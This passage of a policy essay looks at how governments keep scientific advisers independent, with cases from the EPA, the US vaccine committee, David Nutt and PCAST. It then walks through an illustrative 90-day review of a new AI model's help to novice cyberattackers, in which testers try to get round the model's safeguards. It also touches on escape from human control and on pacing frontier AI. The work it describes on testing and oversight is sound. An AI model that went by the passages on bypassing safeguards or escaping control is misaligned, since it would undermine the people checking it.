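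In February the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. It dropped the report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters", as it explained in a footnote, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*. The agency argued that the repeal rested on legal interpretation, not science. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that the EPA administrator still expressed doubts about the 2009 science but didn't rely on them.

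The lawsuit and the rebuttal probably helped to remove the report from the final rule, as did a National Academies review that found the evidence for harm had grown stronger since 2009. E&E News' *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* suggests that officials didn't want to defend the group's science before a judge. So the law helped to keep bad advice out of the legal record, but it didn't affect the decision, and the ruling came six months after the proposal had used the report.

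### Replacing the vaccine advisers

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should get which vaccines. He wrote that the committee had been "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest" and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence. Two days later he named eight replacements.

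The conflicts of interest Kennedy described had been a real problem, but the committee had largely solved it. Genevieve Kanter and her colleagues reported in *JAMA* that August that 43% of the committee's members declared a conflict in 2000, compared with 5% in 2024. In recent years, most of the declared ties had been research grants, not personal income from vaccine makers.

Advisers may have more conflicts than they declare. In 2009 government inspectors found omissions in nearly all the forms that outside advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the committee's parent agency, had filed in 2007. That finding would justify checking the forms, but the usual steps of disclosure, waiver, recusal and exclusion apply to individuals, and the committee already barred members from voting on a vaccine if they had a conflict over it. If a reviewer had applied those rules to each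 of the 17 members, most would probably have stayed.

Two of the new members, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had been expert witnesses for people suing the vaccine maker Merck. Being paid to give evidence against a company is also a financial interest, though one that favors the company's opponents. A third nominee withdrew during the review of his financial holdings, so officials were still applying the ordinary rules to newcomers.

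Kennedy cited conflicts in general and removed everyone, whereas Scott Pruitt, at the EPA in 2017, wrote a rule that sounded neutral but fell mainly on academics. Each man enforced the conflict rule and also chose the successors, which gave him a reason to find conflicts. A minister who dislikes an AI panel could do the same, because so many AI experts have some link to a lab or to a funder with shares in one. A genuine attempt to remove conflicts would use a standard that existed before the dispute, give reasons for each removal, hold new members to the same standard, and let somebody else fill the empty seats.

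### Dismissing David Nutt

British ministers have been able to dismiss advisers without finding a conflict of interest. In October 2009 Home Secretary Alan Johnson sacked David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In a lecture published that month, Nutt had argued that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than LSD, ecstasy and cannabis. He had also criticised the government for moving cannabis into a more serious legal category against the council's advice. Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and "a campaigner against government policy". Five other members resigned within two weeks.

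Johnson had a point, because Nutt was commenting both on how much harm drugs do, which is mostly a factual question, and on the penalties for possessing them, which ministers are entitled to decide. Officials may also stop sharing information with an adviser who attacks such decisions in public. But Nutt's council was supposed to recommend how the law should classify drugs, so he was repeating advice that the government had asked for. Sacking him warned other advisers that they could give unwelcome advice only in private.

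In March 2010 the government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. The principles allow advisers to publish their research and discuss their advice in public, even when it seems to contradict policy, as long as they respect confidentiality and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should not prejudge the advice, and should explain their reasons when they reject it. Advisers should respect the government's right to weigh other things besides science. An earlier draft asked ministers and advisers to "work together to reach a shared position". Scientists got that phrase removed, since an adviser who has agreed to share the minister's position can't give independent advice.

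The principles are not law, and they mostly make dismissing an adviser politically riskier. The final text still includes a clause that neither side should "undermine mutual trust", which a minister could cite to justify another dismissal like Nutt's.

After his dismissal, Nutt set up an independent committee on drugs with a private donor's money. In 2010 he and two colleagues published a ranking in *The Lancet* that put alcohol above heroin as the most harmful drug in Britain overall. The ranking depended on how they weighed harm to users against harm to others, but anyone could see the scores and dispute them. Someone dismissed from a government AI testing centre couldn't continue their work in this way, because the labs would no longer give them access to unreleased models and confidentiality agreements would cover what they had already seen.

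### Executives on the President's council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a committee of outside experts that advises the White House. It was to have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). The executive order that set it up requires members with "diverse perspectives and expertise" (quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026).

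On 25 March 2026 President Trump named the first 13 members of PCAST, 12 of them from business. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The only university scientist was the physicist John Martinis, a Nobel laureate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were not named, nor was anyone from Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*).

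Earlier presidents chose different kinds of advisers. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* reports that 19 of the 28 members of President Biden's council were academic researchers, as were seven of the 13 in Trump's first term. Taylor's count for the first term is eight of 15. Only two of the seven industry members in that term were chief executives, and the others ran research or technology departments. People in those jobs know in detail how a product works, while a chief executive's main job is to make the company succeed.

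There is a reasonable case for seating executives. PCAST makes recommendations, and few people would mistake these for neutral assessments. Co-chair David Sacks wrote that it would advise on how to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. If that is the goal, people who build chips, data centres and power plants know what stands in the way. Three of the 12 executives, Brin, Huang and Su, belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Su and the heads of the two nuclear-energy companies have doctorates from MIT. Laura Greene, a physicist who served under Biden, called Su and Martinis "outstanding". Staff at a federally funded research centre write most of the council's reports. The president can also still appoint up to 11 more members.

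The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, replies that the council lets executives lobby without needing lobbyists. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, objected that it has no biologist. A more serious difficulty is that almost all of PCAST's members would gain from building AI faster, even though they compete with one another. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, Dell and Oracle supply the servers and data centres, Oklo hopes to sell them electricity, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. The ozone panels, by contrast, mixed rival suppliers with their customers. None of PCAST's 13 members comes from a hospital, bank or insurer that would bear the losses from an AI-assisted attack.

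This has mattered more since October 2026. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force with 120 days to answer questions about AI policy agreed to ask PCAST for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Meta and Google both train frontier models, so Zuckerberg and Brin would be advising on how well companies like their own control their products. EFSA's ban on reviewing one's own work would keep them out of that discussion. PCAST was assembled to recommend how the United States can win, and the argument for seating executives on it for that purpose doesn't justify having them help determine whether the technology is safe.

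The council can also ask federal agencies for scientific and technological information, according to PC Gamer. Unless officials limit this, two frontier model developers could learn what government testers have found about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

### Who the US testing centre answers to

The Biden administration founded the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

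The centre's independence had been shrinking for months before the latest dispute. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor lasted a few months. Representative Ro Khanna's letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), cites press reports that the White House ousted both, but the Associated Press reported that the second resigned. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

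In October a White House official said three senior people from the centre would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A month later *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quoted two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the industry.

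The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions. Its statement mentioned the new task force and the PCAST risk report, and promised "continued U.S. leadership". The official who spoke to The Information gave a fuller reason, saying poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This reason has some merit, because officials need to see test results before a model is released. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

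No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders couldn't tell if someone had. If the centre were still publishing its results, readers could compare them with what the White House said about the same model, and a closer reporting line would be much less worrying. Kratsios also co-chairs PCAST, so one official would supervise some of the government's testers and help lead the council that is writing its risk report. If the testers and the council both reassure the president about a model, he shouldn't treat their views as independent.

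### Which safeguards hold

Legislatures have tried several ways to protect advisers from the officials they advise.

| Safeguard | Where it exists | What it makes harder | How a government got round it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, overlapping terms | US vaccine committee | Filling a whole panel at once | Kennedy dismissed everybody |
| Outside nomination | EPA's pesticide panel, which has to draw its seven permanent members from 12 names that two science agencies put forward | Hand-picking allies | Convene a different group, as Wright did |
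| Dismissal only for cause | National Transportation Safety Board | Punishing an unwelcome finding | Trump removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025 without giving a cause |
| Money from more than one source | Health Effects Institute | Closing a body that causes trouble | Stop paying the government's share |
| Right to publish | UK scientific advisers | Burying a report | Withhold the data, or don't ask for advice |

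Outside nomination is the appointment method hardest to reconcile with a particular government's wishes, so it is rare. The UN's AI panel uses a form of it, in which the Secretary-General proposed the members and governments voted on them despite US opposition. Fixed terms alone do little to protect advisers, because they don't stop a minister from dismissing an adviser early.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility combines several of these protections. It forecasts the public finances, which can make it unpopular with chancellors who want to cut taxes. The chancellor needs the consent of a cross-party committee of MPs to appoint or remove its three senior members, who serve five-year terms. The law gives the office access to the government information it needs and requires it to publish its forecasts. It also forbids the office to examine alternative policies. This keeps it from recommending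 policies, but it also means the office can't tell MPs what each option would do.

In September 2022 Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng could not dismiss the forecasters at the Office for Budget Responsibility, so he bypassed them. He announced £45 billion of tax cuts without asking for a forecast, although the office had offered one. The pound and government bonds fell sharply. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that lets the office publish an assessment on its own initiative when a government makes a large fiscal change without one. An advisory body therefore needs the right to start work without being asked, as well as the right to publish. The EU's AI panel can already issue alerts on its own initiative.

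At an AI testing centre with the same protections, a minister could remove the director only with the agreement of legislators from more than one party. The centre would be legally required to publish its conclusions about each model it tests, but it could withhold attack methods and trade secrets, and delay a report for a few weeks while a lab fixed a flaw. Ministers could still reject its findings.

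These protections make it hard to remove a director who is wrong or has grown too close to the labs, and voters can't do anything about it. That is a reason to define good cause so that it includes a hidden conflict of interest or a refusal to correct errors, and to keep terms to about five years. This matters less for a body that only reports facts, since elected officials still make the decisions. Securing the director's job by law also wouldn't guarantee the US centre access to information. The budget office can demand the Treasury's figures, but the centre sees unreleased models only because the labs have voluntarily agreed to show them.

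## One AI question taken through a combined process

Suppose a minister asks whether a lab's new model would make it much easier for an unskilled person to carry out a damaging cyberattack. In this example, the government, the model, the panel and their results are fictional, but the published studies are real. A law lets the government delay the release for up to 90 days while it investigates, and copy the lab's test records. Few real governments have both powers.

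### The 90-day limit and Anthropic's proposed wait

A review can't take much longer than 90 days, because models change quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows by about 55% in 90 days. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would mean growth of about 30% over the same period.

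Anthropic's chief executive proposed a wait of similar length for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen. During that period, a lab couldn't use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The limit would apply to the lab's internal use of the model, not its release to customers, but a government could run a release review during the same wait.

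The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. By day 14 of the illustration, officials would have written the question, chosen the experts and spent one week testing. Labs would probably resist 90 days. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the company's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

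Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI were six model generations from escaping human control, the 14-day waits in Anthropic's plan would delay this by 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits unless rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make AI's risks very small.

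*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb fixed costs that small developers can't. A rule that covered only the most capable models would meet much of this objection. But it would miss the smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which worry some safety advocates.

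In September, Karpf (2026) wrote about Amodei's first essay in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a model for evaluators, and Karpf argued that these supervisors are effective only because government penalties back them. The November plan partly addresses this objection with a request for legal power to block training and releases.

### Eight stages

| Stage | Days | People | Document | Channel it narrows |
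|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | 1–7 | Chair, two officials, two security specialists, one lab engineer | Question sheet and test plan | Evidence |
| Collect evidence | 8–50 | 12 institute testers, 180 novices, four lab engineers | Evidence file with a public summary | Evidence, money |
| Sort the experts | 1–10 | Three reviewers, 36 candidates | Public register with a reason for each decision | People, choice of advisers |
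| Elicit estimates | 51–58 | 12 voting experts, five non-voting, two facilitators | Each expert's ranges and reasons | People |
| Hold one adversarial session | 59–66 | Two teams of three, a referee, the voting experts | List of agreed and disputed statements | Evidence |
| Write findings | 67–75 | The 12 voting experts, two writers | Findings with dissents | People |
| Set out options | 76–84 | Six people from outside the panel | Options paper without a ranking | None, but it keeps policy out of the findings |
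| Decide | 85–90 | The minister | Published reasons | Choice of advisers, by exposing selective use of advice |

A public testing institute runs the first six stages. It pays everyone from a fixed budget that no lab can withdraw. It needs test networks, a pool of novices and a list of candidate experts before the process begins.

### Framing the question and testing the model

Officials define three vague terms in the minister's question. They take "unskilled" to mean the level that AISI calls "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about hacking. An attack is "damaging" if it locks the patient records on a copy of a hospital's network. To judge "much easier", officials compare the AI model with a search engine and with the best model that the public can already use.

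The second comparison matters because holding back a new model achieves little if a downloadable one already gives novices the same help. Downloadable models reach the cyber ability of the best closed models about four to seven months later, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Officials define "much easier" as a gain of at least 15 percentage points over the best available model. That threshold is a value judgement, so they label it as one and publish it before anybody sees a result. The lab and its critics may each add two questions.

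RAND ran a trial of this kind for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, dividing 157 people into groups with and without AI tools (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Novices with AI completed the easiest attack 18 percentage points more often than novices without it, but the gains across the attacks were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder ones.

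RAND published that result on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running newer public models, had solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. An official who read only the first study would have badly underestimated what models already on sale could do.

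In the illustration, the institute therefore lets novices use the new model as an agent that can act on its own. It randomly assigns 180 novices to three groups of 60. Three succeed with a search engine (5%), 15 with the best public model (25%) and 27 with the new model (45%). The gain over the public model is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37. The new model probably passes the 15-point line, but the trial can't rule out a smaller gain.

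The novices use the model with its safeguards on. Safeguards affect the result, since half of RAND's participants with AI had requests refused. Skilled testers separately try to get round the safeguards. The institute also reads the lab's full test records and reruns its most important tests. Four lab engineers help set up the model and correct factual mistakes, but they don't analyse the results.

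### Experts, estimates and the main disagreement

Scientific academies and professional bodies nominated the 36 candidates. Three reviewers apply a published table of conflicts of interest. Under it, 20 candidates may vote, 10 lab employees and shareholders may give explanations but not vote, and six may not take part because they are negotiating jobs with a lab or haven't completed their declarations. The reviewers draw the 12 voters by lot from the 20, with places reserved for each field, so the minister can't pick allies.

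The experts estimate how many ransomware attacks on hospitals the national cybersecurity agency will record in the next year, with and without the release. The agency recorded 40 last year. If the facilitators have at least ten good test questions, they weight the experts by their record on those questions. Otherwise, they weight the experts equally.

A real elicitation gives reason to treat the numbers cautiously. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

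The 12 voters broadly agree that there would be about 45 attacks without the release. With it, seven expect 45 to 50 and five expect 65 to 90. An average of about 58 would match nobody's view, so the institute publishes both groups' estimates. The voters' reasons show that they disagree mainly about defenders. Nobody monitored the trial's networks, because building defended ones for 180 people would have taken too long.

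Published research doesn't settle the point. Sperisen and colleagues' targets had no active defenders either. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), an agent running DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model without human help failed to gain a foothold on any machine inside the test network. The two studies used different models and targets, so either difference could explain the gap in results.

For the adversarial session, three experts from each group agree on a further test and state beforehand which results would change their minds. The 42 novices who succeeded with either AI model try again against a defended network. Six of the 27 who used the new model succeed, and three of the 15 who used the public one. If everyone who failed without defenders would also fail against them, the success rates for the original groups are 10% and 5%. The new model's advantage falls from 20 percentage points to five, and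 with so few successes the true difference could be zero.

Both teams accept this result. They now disagree only about how many hospitals have someone watching their networks at night, which the health ministry can find out.

### Findings, options and a decision

The panel reports the measured gains with their uncertainty. It has medium confidence that the model makes attacks on undefended hospitals much easier, and low confidence about defended ones. It says for each finding whether anyone outside the lab checked the evidence. Two voters dissent, and the report prints their argument that agents will soon need so little human help that novices' mistakes won't matter. The findings lapse if the lab changes the model or its safeguards.

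Six people who took no part in the fact-finding then draw up four options. They include a hospital manager, a software maker, an economist and a civil-liberties lawyer. The government could allow the release now, give software companies and hospitals 45 days' early access, limit the model to vetted customers, or hold it until its safeguards pass a specified test. Their paper explains who would gain and lose from each option.

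The minister chooses early access. She publishes her reasons, including the weight she gives to hospitals' safety over the lab's sales. If she rejects a finding, she has to say which one and why. She can't claim that the panel made the choice, because it never recommended anything.

### If the lab withholds its internal results

If the lab lets the institute use the model but refuses to hand over its internal records, the novice trial and the test against defenders can still go ahead. The panel won't see the lab's failed safeguard tests or its records of how criminals used earlier models. It can report how much the model helped novices in the trial, but it can't check whether the lab has already found an easy way round the safeguards.

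If the lab refuses access to the model as well, the testers have only its last public one. Suppose that model is five months old. At the rate AISI measured, its successor would handle cyber tasks about twice as long as those the public model can handle. But AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and its tests limit each model's computing, which understates what the best models can do. The panel could still report that novices succeed 25% of the time with the public model, and that the new one would probably help them at least as much unless the lab has strengthened its safeguards. It couldn't tell the minister whether the gain exceeds 15 points.

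The panel would report insufficient evidence, list the missing records and say that the lab has them. It would give no weight to the lab's assurance that the model is safe, but it wouldn't treat the refusal as proof of danger either, since the lab may be protecting trade secrets. The law should set the consequence of refusing in advance. Refusing delays the lab's own release if the 90 days start only when it hands over the model and the records. Otherwise, the lab can wait out the 90 days without handing them over.

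### If two-thirds of the experts hold lab shares

Now suppose that 24 of the 36 candidates own shares in a frontier lab. Four of the other 12 have different conflicts or no time, leaving eight voters. If the government instead let everyone vote and took the median, shareholders who leaned the same way would determine the result by themselves, because a median limits the effect of one skewed answer but not of 24 out of 36.

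The eight vote. The shareholders explain their views and give estimates, which the institute publishes separately. If both groups expect about 50 attacks, the conflict of interest probably has little effect on this answer, although both may be making the same mistake. If the eight expect 65 and the shareholders 45, the minister knows how much the forecast depends on whom she asks, but not which group is right, because the shareholders may also have better information. An expert who owns shares only in a rival lab may prefer a delay, so the register should name the companies.

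This failure affects the trial results much less than the forecasts, so the panel would have to rely more on the trials and give wider ranges for everything else. It could also recruit from nearby fields, such as people who defend banks, and have AI specialists explain the model to them.

Some shareholders could become eligible by selling their shares. That is getting easier at Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, though former staff may have to wait until any restrictions on sales end.

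### Proposed AI bodies

Existing proposals would cover some of these stages. Kalkar and colleagues want independent evaluators to apply criteria that lawmakers have set, not to decide which risks need regulation. Connecticut's pilot scheme of May 2026 works this way, with up to five organisations assessing AI systems against the state's standards. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports that developers have given evaluators extremely short deadlines. A timetable set in law would prevent this.

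Amodei's plan gives more power to officials. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that government agencies or testers they license would examine models, and the government could block a training run through a defined administrative process. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train. If one agency both judged the danger and ordered the block, it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because the public would blame it for an attack but might never notice the benefits lost when it blocked a model. Putting findings and decisions in separate documents, as the Red Book recommended, would reduce this problem even within a single agency.

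### What emergency advice loses

Britain's Covid-19 response shows what can go wrong when advisers have days instead of months. On 16 March 2020, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) estimated that cases were doubling every five or six days, which means about a sixfold increase over two weeks. A week later, it estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three to four days, which means about a 16-fold increase over two weeks. SAGE was using the data it had, which were late and incomplete.

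Speed also made it harder to see who was advising. The government didn't publish SAGE's membership until May 2020, after the *Guardian* had revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, attended meetings. Ministers said they were "following the science", though SAGE didn't assess the economic costs of a lockdown. The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2025 that SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but had been less effective because the government lacked clear objectives. Publishing advisers' names and writing down the question they are asked takes hours, so governments should do both even in an emergency.

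Researchers can also produce good evidence quickly if they have prepared for it. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid patient on 19 March 2020. On 16 June, its researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They had kept the design simple, and hospitals across a single health service could enrol patients. An AI testing institute with standing networks and a pool of novices would have a similar advantage.

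Some AI findings need less preparation. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Specialists who have the details of such an attack can check the mathematics without the model that found it.

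If criminals were already using the new model against hospitals, the minister might need advice in 14 days. The institute could still publish the question, the register of experts and any dissents. It would have to replace the novice trial with a few days of testing by its own staff, and ask for one round of estimates without an adversarial session. Most importantly, it would lose the test against defenders, which reduced the measured gain from 20 points to five. The panel should therefore mark its findings as provisional and finish the full process while any emergency restrictions are in force.
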